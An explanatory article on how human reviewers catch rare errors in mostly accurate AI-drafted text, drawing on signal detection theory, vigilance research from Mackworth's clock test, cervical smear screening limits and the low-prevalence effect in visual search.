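# Finding rare errors in mostly correct AI-generated text

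## The reviewing task and what the error rate does to it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft text that people sign, publish or act on, from investment memos to court filings. The usual safeguard is a person who reads the draft before it goes out. Courts have begun to add this check to their rules. In September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed that a human verify the authorities and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI, according to *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automatic fact-checking. Software makers also rely on human review. Anthropic's documentation for its published set of reference agents for financial work describes everything they produce as "staged for human sign-off", as Luo, Gong and colleagues note in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026).

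The job is hard because the drafts are mostly right. A reviewer would quickly reject a text with an error in every other sentence, but a text with one error in a hundred statements reads well, and the reviewer goes through ninety-nine sound statements for each bad one. Researchers have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, first with radar operators and later with baggage screeners and radiologists, and their terms also apply to reviewing text.

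The prevalence, or base rate, of errors is the share of statements that are wrong. A miss is a wrong statement that the reviewer lets through, and a false alarm is a correct statement that the reviewer marks as wrong. Sensitivity is the reviewer's ability to tell wrong statements from correct ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before marking a statement as wrong. Calling a reviewer "careful" doesn't distinguish between the two. A reviewer may mark many statements because they are good at spotting errors or because they mark on slight suspicion, and knowing which requires counting the false alarms.

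### What there is to find

Suppose a reviewer is checking an AI-written brief with 50 factual statements in roughly 1,000 words. An attentive reviewer could find some kinds of errors from the brief alone, such as a total that doesn't match its rows, or a merger that has one date in the second paragraph and another in the ninth.

Luo and colleagues reproduce a memo on Home Depot, written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that contains a good example of such an error. The memo puts the company's net sales for the quarter at $39.7 billion. Its section on the latest quarter then gives sales of $52.8 billion for building materials alone, and the three product lines it lists add up to about $153 billion. Anyone who compares these numbers can see the error, because one product line can't have higher sales than the whole company. Presumably the model put full-year figures into a quarterly section.

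That memo has another error. In three sections it lists comparable sales growth, a standard measure of how a retailer's established stores are doing, as "not disclosed", but the earnings release reports an increase of 0.8%. Because "not disclosed" is an ordinary entry in such a table, a reader could find the error only by checking the release, not by rereading the memo.

Wrong dates, slightly wrong figures and invented references, like the missing growth figure, can be found only by checking a source. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 statements about heart disease that an automatic checker had already accepted, and found five that were slightly wrong. Two gave the threshold for a type of fast heart rhythm as 175 beats a minute instead of the European guideline's 170, and another raised a Class IIa recommendation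 to Class I, the strongest grade. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education research, found 30 references with fabricated details in 14 published papers. One of these references has a real title and the correct venue, but every author's name is wrong.

Some statements have no source that a reviewer can reach. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an audit of 20,092 claims from a model-written encyclopedia. As the encyclopedia moved from its starting topics to more obscure ones, the share of claims that the auditors could confirm fell from 94% to 56%. The share they could show to be false stayed under 2% throughout, while the share they could not check grew. Reviewers instructed only to "find the errors" have to decide for themselves how to treat such claims, which are neither supported nor refuted.

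When an error can be found only by checking a source, fluent prose gives no sign of it. A model writes by choosing likely continuations of the words so far, and this process produces "170 beats a minute" and "175 beats a minute" in the same grammar and tone. The quality of a human author's writing is some evidence of its accuracy. Someone who misspells names and muddles paragraphs has probably been careless with the facts too, and *GauntletScore* observes that well-organized text used to suggest that somebody had done the work. A model produces well-organized text without doing that work. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, calls these systems "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*.

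Most wrong answers came without any sign of doubt in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of simple questions given to 18 models. One of those models, Claude Fable 5.2, labeled the wrong answers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Nobody labeled the correct answers, so it remains unclear whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

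### How often strong models are wrong

In late 2026, the five best models on the same test answered 96% to 98% of its 544 questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times. The five models averaged 85.8%. A model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the other variants, so its past errors are little help to a reviewer in predicting where it will make the next ones.

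Those percentages don't convert directly into an error rate for written briefs. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already gotten wrong, which raises the error rate, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But the errors resemble those in the cardiology answers. In 40% of the failures, the model was off by one or had a single element wrong.

The memo study is the closer measure for running text. Luo and colleagues had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos on 30 companies over 12 quarters, using only official filings and related company documents, then checked the memos' 77,272 claims with an automatic verifier. The verifier flagged between 1.17% and 1.77% of the claims as contradicted by the documents, depending on the agent. People rechecked 200 of these contradictions and confirmed 188.

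The true rate may be somewhat higher. The verifier could not settle another 5% to 11% of claims, which the study doesn't count as errors. The study's audit of claims labeled "verified" still has blank placeholders in place of results, so we don't know how many wrong claims the verifier passed. On the other hand, the agents ran on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed, so the current rate may be lower. One error in a hundred statements is a fair working figure for a draft that a model writes when given the right documents.

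Reported error rates are much higher for other tasks and measures. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two automatic checkers over 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One checker found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were unsupported according to both. *GauntletScore* cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara on which, in October 2026, the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarizing a document. "Unsupported" is a wider category than "wrong", which explains part of the difference. Still, an office should be wary of using anyone else's figure, including 1%, as the error rate for its own drafts.

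### From statements to documents

A reader of the 50-statement brief cares more about whether it contains anything false than about the average statement. If each of n statements is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 50, that is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. If a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, which most people would call a good review, and the office corrects every error caught, the error rate per statement drops to 0.3%. The chance that the brief still contains an error is then 13.9%, or about one brief in seven.

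The memo study lets us check the formula against real documents. The Claude memos averaged 49.8 claims with 1.28% contradicted, almost exactly as in the example. The formula predicts that 47% of them contain at least one contradicted claim, and 40.6% did. For the Codex memos it predicts 68%, but only 36.9% had one because the errors were clustered. Codex memos with any contradicted claims had three on average, and 25 of the 360 memos had six or more. At a given error rate, clustering means that fewer documents contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. A reviewer who finds one error in such a draft has good reason to go back over the rest.

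The error rate also affects how likely a reviewer's query is to identify a real error. For example, a reviewer might check 1,000 statements, or twenty briefs, catching 70% of errors and wrongly querying 3% of correct statements.

| | 10% of statements wrong | 1% of statements wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 100 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 70 | 7 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 3 |
| Correct statements queried | 27 | about 30 |
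| Share of queries that are right | 72% | 19% |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns. When 10% of statements are wrong, nearly three in four queries are about real errors. When 1% are wrong, four in five queries are groundless, because correct statements outnumber errors 99 to 1. Most reviewers who sent back 37 queries and learned that 30 of the queried statements were correct would probably start querying less.

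When errors are rare, a clean review is weak evidence of how carefully the reviewer worked. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors and checks every query against the source, which eliminates the groundless ones. At 10% prevalence, this reviewer would report no errors in fewer than 3% of briefs, so a clean report is a reason to ask what happened. At 1%, the same reviewer would report no errors in 70% of briefs, and someone who approves everything unread would do so in all of them. A single clean report therefore hardly distinguishes the two, even though the chance that an error remains is 14% if it came from the first and 39.5% if it came from the second.

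Plain accuracy is misleading here because a reviewer can score higher by not reading. Someone who approves all 1,000 statements unread is right about 99% of them, while the reviewer who reads them is right about 96.7%, because of the false alarms.

An office could try to measure the catch rate instead, but twenty briefs contain only about ten errors, and someone would first have to use another method to find the errors the reviewer missed. Even then, catching seven out of ten would not be unusual for a reviewer whose true rate is 50% or for one whose true rate is 85%.

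### Where a reviewer should set the threshold

The reviewer in the table keeps the same habits at both error rates, but real reviewers can change theirs. Signal detection theory describes how they should. Researchers developed it in the early 1950s, partly from work on radar. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of a person on a foggy street who hears what might be footsteps and has to decide from this noisy evidence whether someone is there.

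Signal detection theory treats a reviewer's suspicion of each statement as a single number. The numbers for correct statements form a bell curve around a low value, and those for wrong statements form an overlapping curve of equal width around a higher value. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"). The reviewer queries every statement above a cutoff called the criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more errors but raises more false alarms. With d' fixed, a reviewer cannot reduce misses without adding false alarms, as Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) note in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*.

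The best place for the line follows from comparing two costs. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Letting a statement through costs the price of a miss times the probability that the statement is wrong. Querying it costs the price of a false alarm times the probability that it is correct. The reviewer should query when the first product is larger. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a statement is wrong equal the prior odds, p/(1 − p), times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a wrong statement arouses this much suspicion than a correct one does. Rearranging gives the rule: query when the likelihood ratio exceeds

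[(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

If β is this threshold, the line is at d'/2 + ln(β)/d' on the scale of suspicion, measured from the peak for correct statements. When β is 1, ln(β) is 0 and the line is midway between the peaks, which is the neutral position. The table below gives the results for a reviewer with a d' of 2.

| Statements wrong | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold β | Errors caught | Correct statements queried |
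|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 84% | 16% |

In the first three rows, a miss and a false alarm count as equally bad, and only the prevalence changes. The best catch rate falls from 84% to about 10%, even though the reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and effort stay the same. In 1,000 statements with ten errors, this reviewer catches one error, misses nine and raises a false alarm in about half of such reviews. That averages 9.5 mistakes, against ten for someone who doesn't read at all. Holding to the neutral line would have caught eight of the ten errors but raised 157 false alarms. If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the reviewer is right to let nearly everything pass.

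A groundless query is seldom as bad as a missed error. Suppose a groundless query wastes three minutes on looking something up. A miss 99 times as bad would take about five hours to put right, and a wrong figure in a published report or a court filing can easily take longer. At that ratio, the harm of a miss offsets the rarity of errors, and the best threshold is again the neutral one. The 157 groundless queries, about eight per brief, are then worth the time they take. Over the 1,000 statements, the total time lost, including misses, equals that of 314 groundless queries with the neutral threshold and 894 with the strict one.

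When errors are rare, it is therefore rational to miss some of them, and a reviewer who lets most through may be acting sensibly given the error rate and the consequences they face themselves. Missing errors becomes a fault when each miss does a lot of harm. But that harm often falls on someone other than the reviewer, who spends the three minutes and puts up with the irritated author while somebody else loses the five hours. A reviewer who weighs only the consequences they feel will flag too little for the organization's good, even if they aren't lazy.

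The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a reviewer's record how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a false alarm, to justify the reviewer's threshold for flagging errors. The reviewer who catches 70% of errors with 3% false alarms has a d' of about 2.4. At 1% prevalence, this reviewer's threshold is the best available if a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At 10% prevalence, it is the best available if a miss is less than twice as bad.

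All of this assumes a respectable d', but measured values can be much lower. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had inserted errors into the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and doubted 10% of the correct assessments, giving a d' of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off on the rating scale, compared with 55% of those that were four points off. This d' is only a rough guide for briefs, because about a quarter of the ratings were wrong and the experts were judging scores instead of checking facts. But at an error rate of 1%, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, a reviewer with a d' of 1.1 should catch fewer than one error in a thousand.

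When an error can't be detected from the text alone, a reader who has neither the source nor independent knowledge of the subject has a d' near zero. The two bell curves nearly coincide, so moving the line changes how many statements the reader queries but barely changes the fraction of those statements that are wrong. Checking the source separates the curves, but it takes time, and how much time is worth spending is a separate calculation.

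Early evidence suggested that people set their thresholds near the best point, but later work is less favorable. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *The human use of information*, reported two experiments on vision and concluded that observers tend toward the behavior that maximizes expected gain. Lynn and colleagues, however, cite several studies in which people did not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs. Landy notes that for baggage screeners and radiologists, the rarity of targets favors a strict criterion while the seriousness of a miss favors a lenient one, and judges people poorly equipped to find the best point when the odds are far from even. In visual search, people tend to err on the strict side and miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) confirms this pattern across 29 publications.

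If an employer responds by counting only the errors reviewers catch, reviewers will instead raise too many false alarms, since the surest way to a perfect score is to query everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same threshold formula to checking AI-assisted work, recommends scoring false alarms as well, and placing true but surprising statements alongside the wrong ones. Its authors work for an institute that is developing such a test commercially, but the need to score false alarms follows from the formula.

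## Long watches and daily quotas: the clock test and cervical smear screening

During the Second World War, British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay in search of German submarines. An observer watched a radar screen for the small blip that indicated one. These observers were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, yet the longer they watched, the more blips they missed, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In 1943 the British air force brought in the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. The air force also needed to decide how long a radar shift should be.

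### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with his Clock Test, published in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in steps of 0.3 inches, one every second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches, and participants had to press a key whenever they saw this double jump. *Vigilance*, a review by See (2014) for Sandia National Laboratories, gives these dimensions. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the double jump came 12 times in 20 minutes. The pointer makes 1,200 movements in that time, so the prevalence was 1%, the same as the working figure for errors in AI drafts.

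According to the National Academies, detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, then more slowly until the end. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Later experiments with other signals produced much the same curve. According to See, the decline is typically complete 20 to 35 minutes into a session, with at least half of it in the first 15 minutes.

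A ten percent loss is modest for such a famous effect. If a reviewer who catches 70% of errors in a 50-statement brief caught a tenth fewer, the chance that an error remains after the review would rise from 13.9% to about 17%. If the catch rate fell by ten percentage points, the chance would rise to 18%. An office would want to avoid that increase, but most of the risk would remain even with a fresh reviewer.

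Mackworth also varied the conditions. Some participants worked for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them, and the break completely restored their performance. Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched the clock. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when it came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder. In a third variation, participants had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference.

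The telephone message and the danger warning both amounted to requests for more effort, but only the telephone message worked. Klein and Feltmate (2025), who review the field's history in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute its effect to the interruption. They say that a salient interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be attentive did nothing. An instruction to "review carefully" at the top of an AI draft looks a lot like the danger warning.

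### Why detection falls

A missed double jump has several possible explanations. An hour of staring may have used up a limited supply of attention, so that the watcher can no longer tell a double jump from a single one. The task may be so dull that the watcher is thinking about something else. Or the watcher may have learned how rarely the pointer double-jumps, and now wants stronger evidence before pressing the key.

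False alarms help to tell these explanations apart. If attention is depleted, sensitivity drops, and the watcher misses more signals but gives no fewer false alarms. If the watcher expects fewer signals, the criterion becomes stricter, and both correct detections and false alarms fall. Mind wandering is harder to identify because someone whose mind is elsewhere doesn't press the key, which also reduces both.

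A good deal of evidence supports falling expectation. Experimenters usually give people a short practice session in which signals come much more often than they will during the watch, as Teichner (1972) complains in *Predicting Human Performance III*, an analysis of 37 vigilance studies. Participants therefore begin the watch expecting too many signals. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of 30 published studies in which people at first reported more signals than there were, then cut back toward the true number and missed more signals as a result.

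In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the prevalence of targets directly. Participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds, and in 2% to 36% of the rows, depending on the group, one disk was slightly larger than the rest. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall during the session. Participants' criterion for reporting a target became stricter, especially if they saw few targets, while their sensitivity stayed the same. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the experiments of the 1970s and concluded that a stricter criterion often accounts for the whole decline in hits and almost always for part of it.

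The threshold formula predicts this for a watcher who starts out overestimating how often signals occur and then learns the true rate. But expectation can't fully explain it, because half an hour's rest completely restored the performance of Mackworth's participants, and rest does not change how often the pointer jumps.

The case for depleted attention depends on measurements of sensitivity (d'), which have conflicted since 1963. That year, J. Mackworth and Taylor found that d' fell during a watch for brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand, while Broadbent and Gregory found only that participants in their own tasks adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. In 1979, Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results with experiments in which d' declined only when events came quickly and the watcher also had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

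In 1995, a meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that the loss was much more widespread. They collected 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and compared sensitivity in the first and last periods of each watch. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. The average effect size (the drop in sensitivity divided by a measure of the random variation in the scores) was 0.71.

Thomson and colleagues argue that much of this loss is an artifact. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms even at the start. Suppose a watcher's hit rate falls from 90% to 80% over an hour, with no false alarms at either time. The watcher may simply have become stricter, but because false alarms cannot fall below zero, the usual calculation shows a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues therefore asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals and mixed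 in lures, the names of animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When they compared only the targets with the lures, the criterion still became stricter over time but sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree that they had.

Newer methods, which vary the strength of the signal and fit a curve to the responses, can separate sensitivity from lapses, when a person fails to respond however obvious the signal is. The first study to use them found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies with the same approach confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. This favors mind wandering over depletion. An older experiment also supports mind wandering, because a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly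 reduced the decline, and half a minute seems a short time to restore depleted attention.

On this evidence, a stricter criterion is the best-established cause of the decline, followed by lapses. A true loss of sensitivity is plausible for fast tasks that burden memory, but doubtful for other tasks. Klein and Feltmate expect that several causes often operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task.

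### How far the clock resembles a page

Shalev begins with a comparison to reading, where spotting one misspelling in a sentence is easy but reviewing a long text is harder. However, watching a clock differs from reading a text in ways that matter for the result.

A watcher whose attention lapses for a few seconds might miss a double jump, which is over in a moment. A wrong date stays on the page until the reader gets to it, and the reader can go back. By 1971 Broadbent had concluded from the experiments then available that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. The National Academies add that longer signals are easier to detect, with the benefit leveling off at about four seconds.

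Whether the signal moves may also matter. When Teichner combined the results of the 37 studies, he found that detection of still signals, such as a change in brightness, fell slightly, and that this drop was essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Detection of moving signals, such as a jumping clock hand, fell further, and he attributed the extra loss to tired eyes. He also wrote that none of the studies met his original standards, and that few had established how well people detected the signal before the watch began.

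More realistic tasks give mixed results. From the 1960s onward, critics objected that close simulations of radar and sonar search did not show the classic curve. The National Academies describe experiments by Adams and his associates in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed many signals throughout. But when Jerison had people watch three displays at once, performance declined from the first signal, and nobody has a rule that explains both results.

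In the 1995 meta-analysis, the tasks most like checking text used letters or digits and kept everything needed for the judgment in view, as when a reviewer has the statement and the source side by side. The predicted loss of sensitivity in such tasks rose from close to zero at the slowest pace to an effect size of about 0.5 at the fastest. But only one of the 138 conditions combined this kind of material with a slow pace, so the near-zero estimate is mostly extrapolation. Many reviewers also don't have the source open and compare the statement with what they remember. Parasuraman's participants lost sensitivity when they had to compare from memory and events came fast.

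The most important difference is that people reviewing text set their own pace. Mackworth's pointer moved once a second regardless of the watcher, but a person reading a memo can slow down over a suspicious table or skim the last three pages. The first sign of boredom may therefore be faster reading. A test of text reviewers would need to record reading time as well as the errors caught in each half-hour, because a bored reviewer might get through twice as many pages in the second half-hour and the error count alone would not show it.

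Falling expectation probably also affects people reviewing text, since it does not depend on watching a moving pointer. A reviewer who has read 400 correct statements in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. The National Academies cite several studies in which people who first trained with frequent signals later detected more than people who had trained with rare ones, regardless of how common signals were in the later test. This suggests that a reviewer's early experience with a tool may affect how well they detect errors for some time. Someone who first reviewed AI drafts when they were full of errors may read today's better ones with more suspicion than a colleague who started last month.

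### A daily limit for cervical smears

Screening cervical smears is closer to reviewing text. A laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches a slide of cells from a patient's cervix under a microscope for abnormal ones that may signal cancer or its early stages. Most slides are normal. The slide stays still, and the screener decides how long to look at it. Laboratories also face commercial pressure, since screening more slides per worker lowers their costs.

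In the United States, federal rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) forbid anyone to examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. The limit applies to a screener's total across laboratories, so someone with jobs at two laboratories cannot examine 100 slides at each. The regulation also states that the number "must not be employed as an individual's performance target" (quoted in Roberson, 2012, a public comment to a federal advisory committee). Official guidance to inspectors adds that not everyone can examine 100 slides accurately in a day.

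Each laboratory's technical supervisor therefore has to set a personal limit for each screener, based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months. The supervisor judges performance by comparing their own readings of certain slides with the screener's. The laboratory must also have a qualified person review again at least 10% of the gynecologic cases that its screeners called negative. One-person laboratories are exempt because they have no second reviewer.

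The 10% review can catch few of the missed cases. Suppose that 1% of slides are abnormal, that a screener catches 70% of those, that the laboratory picks the tenth at random, and that the second reader is as good as the first. Out of 1,000 slides, the screener misses three abnormal ones. On average, the sample will include 0.3 of these and the second reader will catch 0.21, or about 7% of the missed abnormalities.

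The review works somewhat better as a way to measure the screener, but it is slow. A screener working at the full limit for 125 days, roughly six months, would examine 12,500 slides. The review would find between two and three misses for the screener who catches 70% and between four and five for one who catches only 50%. Chance could easily hide that difference. Most reviewers of AI drafts will see far fewer than 12,500 items in half a year. Laboratories can learn more from slides whose diagnosis they already know.

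Evans and colleagues tested cytologists in 2011 and found that these professionals, too, missed a larger share of abnormalities when abnormalities were rare. Cervical screening combines low prevalence with a production quota, and a daily limit on slides addresses only the quota.

### How fast is too fast

A screener who examines 100 slides in an eight-hour day has 4.8 minutes for each, including paperwork and breaks. Regulators have both raised and lowered the limit. In August 2026, the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed revisions that would limit a screener to 80 gynecologic slides in 24 hours, in a workday of at least eight hours. That allows six minutes a slide. Laboratories could instead apply a combined limit of 100 slides for gynecologic and other specimens.

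The daily limit rose for screeners who used machines. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first device that helps screeners by examining each slide before they do, and set the maximum at 200 slides a day, or 2.4 minutes each. A competing device received a limit of 170 five years later. These figures come from *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, an article in CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists. The general limit of 100 predated these devices, and Roberson cited this when asking for rules flexible enough to accommodate new technology.

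The devices were supposed to make screening more sensitive. An article in CAP Today, citing a review by Renshaw and Elsheikh, reports that this gain shrinks in proportion as screeners work faster. It also reports that accuracy depends directly on the time screeners spend on slides, and that a heavier workload brings more false negatives. It gives the limit for the same devices as 100 slides a day, presumably because it counts partly viewed slides differently, and still considers that too high for most screeners. The article is a summary in a trade magazine and doesn't give the size of the loss, so a laboratory can't use it to estimate how many extra misses to expect from ten more slides a day.

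An automatic checker that runs before human review may well find errors the reviewer would have missed. But if the office responds by doubling the number of drafts per reviewer, reviewers may hurry and miss enough other errors to cancel the gain.

Laboratory experiments on vigilance also support the view that pace matters. When the events to be inspected come faster, people detect fewer signals and respond to them more slowly, and their performance tends to decline more steeply over the watch. The National Academies cite experiments in which a faster pace did harm even when the probability that an event was a signal stayed constant. This control matters because a faster pace can also make signals a smaller share of events. If an experimenter doubles the number of pointer movements but not the number of double jumps, each movement is half as likely to be a double jump.

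A small radiology pilot published in 2015 tested the effect of speed more directly. Radiologists made more serious misses when they read scans at about twice their normal pace. Because the group was so small, the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The scans were also images rather than text, but like text, they stayed still while the reader looked.

At 250 words a minute, a reviewer reads the 1,000-word AI-drafted brief in four minutes. That allows 4.8 seconds for each of its 50 statements, which leaves no time to open a source. Checking every statement at three minutes per lookup would add two and a half hours.

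An office that expects one reviewer to check 20 such briefs a day allows 24 minutes for each. Reading the brief leaves 20 minutes, enough for six or seven lookups. A reviewer who picks statements at random will check about 13% of them, and can expect to find at most 13% of the errors that only a source would reveal. The reviewer could raise that figure by making a better-informed choice of statements, but not by being more alert.

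### Hours, seconds and volume

People arguing about overworked reviewers often conflate how long a reviewer works without a break, how much time each item gets, and how many items the reviewer handles in a day. Daily volume equals working time divided by time per item, but one of the three can change while another stays fixed, and the experiments above did not all vary the same one.

Mackworth kept the pace at one movement per second and lengthened the watch, so his result concerns unbroken time. The experiments on event rate concern the time available per item. The workload evidence from cytology concerns the number of slides, but a screener with more slides to read in the same working day also has less time for each. If that screener misses more abnormalities, the cause may be the hurry, the number of slides or both. The summary in CAP Today emphasizes time per slide, which seems the more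 likely cause for material that doesn't move.

Rules for reviewers differ in the same way, as the following examples show.

| Rule | Unbroken time | Time per item | Items per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half-hour break after every half-hour of work | Limits it to 30 minutes | No limit | No direct limit |
| At most 20 briefs a day | No limit | No limit | 20 |
| At most 80 slides over at least eight hours | No limit | Average of six minutes | 80 |

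A daily cap alone doesn't stop reviewers from rushing. A reviewer allowed 20 briefs a day could approve all of them before lunch, at a few minutes each, without exceeding the cap. Wadsworth Center addresses this by prorating its slide limit over eight hours, so someone who screens for only four hours may examine only half the daily maximum. The limit itself still allows a screener to work for hours without a pause, or to spend ten minutes on one slide and two on the next.

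For text, the time per item probably deserves the most attention. A tired reader can pause without missing anything, which removes much of what made Mackworth's task so hard, and a short break is an easy precaution against the remaining difficulty. But even a rested reviewer can't verify a date in 4.8 seconds. An office can check fairly easily whether its reviewers have enough time by counting the statements in a typical draft that require a source and timing a few lookups. If all the lookups would take two hours and the schedule allows 24 minutes, the reviewers will leave most of those statements unchecked, however alert they are.

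## Searching for rare targets: from Wolfe's 2005 experiment to 2026

In visual search experiments, unlike in Mackworth's clock test, the target usually stays in view until the searcher answers. People still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported this low-prevalence effect in 2005, using a task that somewhat resembled airport baggage screening. Participants searched for a tool in grayscale displays of semitransparent, overlapping objects, as Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) describe. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

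These percentages are shares of the targets present. As targets become rarer, the miss rate rises but the number of missed targets falls. In 1,000 displays, a 7% miss rate on 500 tools means 35 missed tools, while a 30% miss rate on ten tools means three. With one-fiftieth as many targets, people missed about one-twelfth as many. By the same logic, if a model makes a tenth as many errors, reviewers should miss fewer errors than before, but more than a tenth as many. An office that measured its reviewers' catch rate on last year's drafts, which had more errors, will overestimate the share they catch this year.

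### Stricter judgments and shorter searches

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner suggested that people who keep correctly answering "no tool" start to end their searches sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, developed this into an account with two thresholds. The searcher applies the first, the criterion, to each object in turn. The second, the quitting threshold, determines how long they search before answering that there is nothing to find. In their data, the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but sensitivity and the time people took to report a target did not.

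Eye tracking can separate the two causes, because a person who quits early never looks at the target, while a person with a strict criterion looks at it and dismisses it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect in dynamic search*, cite an eye-tracking study in which targets appeared in 10% of displays. In 76% of misses, the searcher had never inspected the target.

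Both also occur when people review a brief. A reviewer who reads "175 beats a minute", feels a slight doubt and lets it pass has a strict criterion. One who had time to open seven sources but approves the brief after two has quit early. When an error shows only in the source, quitting early probably does more harm than a strict criterion, because the statement looks normal and a lower criterion would help little.

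However, early quitting can't explain the whole effect. Becker and colleagues had people watch for a letter among 24 shapes that drifted across the screen for 24 minutes. The task had no "absent" key and no separate displays, so nobody could end a search early. A target appeared in either 10% or 40% of six-second periods, and the low-prevalence effect was about as large as with still displays.

In a second experiment, people searched for Ts and Ls at the same time, with one letter appearing four times as often as the other. They missed the rarer letter more often. Stopping a search early should increase misses equally for both letters, so Becker and colleagues suggest that an "activation threshold" explains the difference. Roughly, an object of a kind people seldom find has to stand out more as a possible target before they attend to it.

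### How large the shift is

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from the 29 publications in their meta-analysis. Each compared low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%). They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). If criteria follow a bell curve, the average searcher at low prevalence demanded more evidence than about 96% of searchers at medium prevalence. For sensitivity, g was 0.13, and the interval included zero.

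The size of the shift varied considerably between studies. Caruso and colleagues calculate that a new study would probably find a shift between −3.50 and −0.10, so its searchers should become stricter, though perhaps only slightly.

They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, so an office shouldn't assume that its senior staff are immune. Time limits and the type of picture made no reliable difference either, although there were too few usable studies of simple shapes to judge those. Some people cope better than others, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. People who found more targets at 10% prevalence also tended to do well at 50%, have a larger visual working memory, be more vigilant, shift attention faster and be more introverted. Together these five factors accounted for more than half of the variation in performance.

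The average shift of 1.80 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, as would happen if small studies with unimpressive results tended to stay unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also identified about 140 eligible effects but could get usable data for fewer than half of them. These problems don't make it likely that the true shift is zero, because the larger, more precise studies also found a shift.

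### Feedback and the opposite drift

Feedback is the main reason for caution in applying this result to offices. In many of the experiments, the computer told participants after every display whether they had answered correctly. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was 0.97 larger in these experiments than in those without feedback, though the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "absent" was correct, so participants quickly learn how rare targets are and become more willing to say "absent".

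Some experiments produced the low-prevalence effect only when participants received feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe this result for matching unfamiliar faces and spotting road hazards. In a search for cancerous blood cells, both novices and experts became stricter with feedback, but neither group changed significantly without it.

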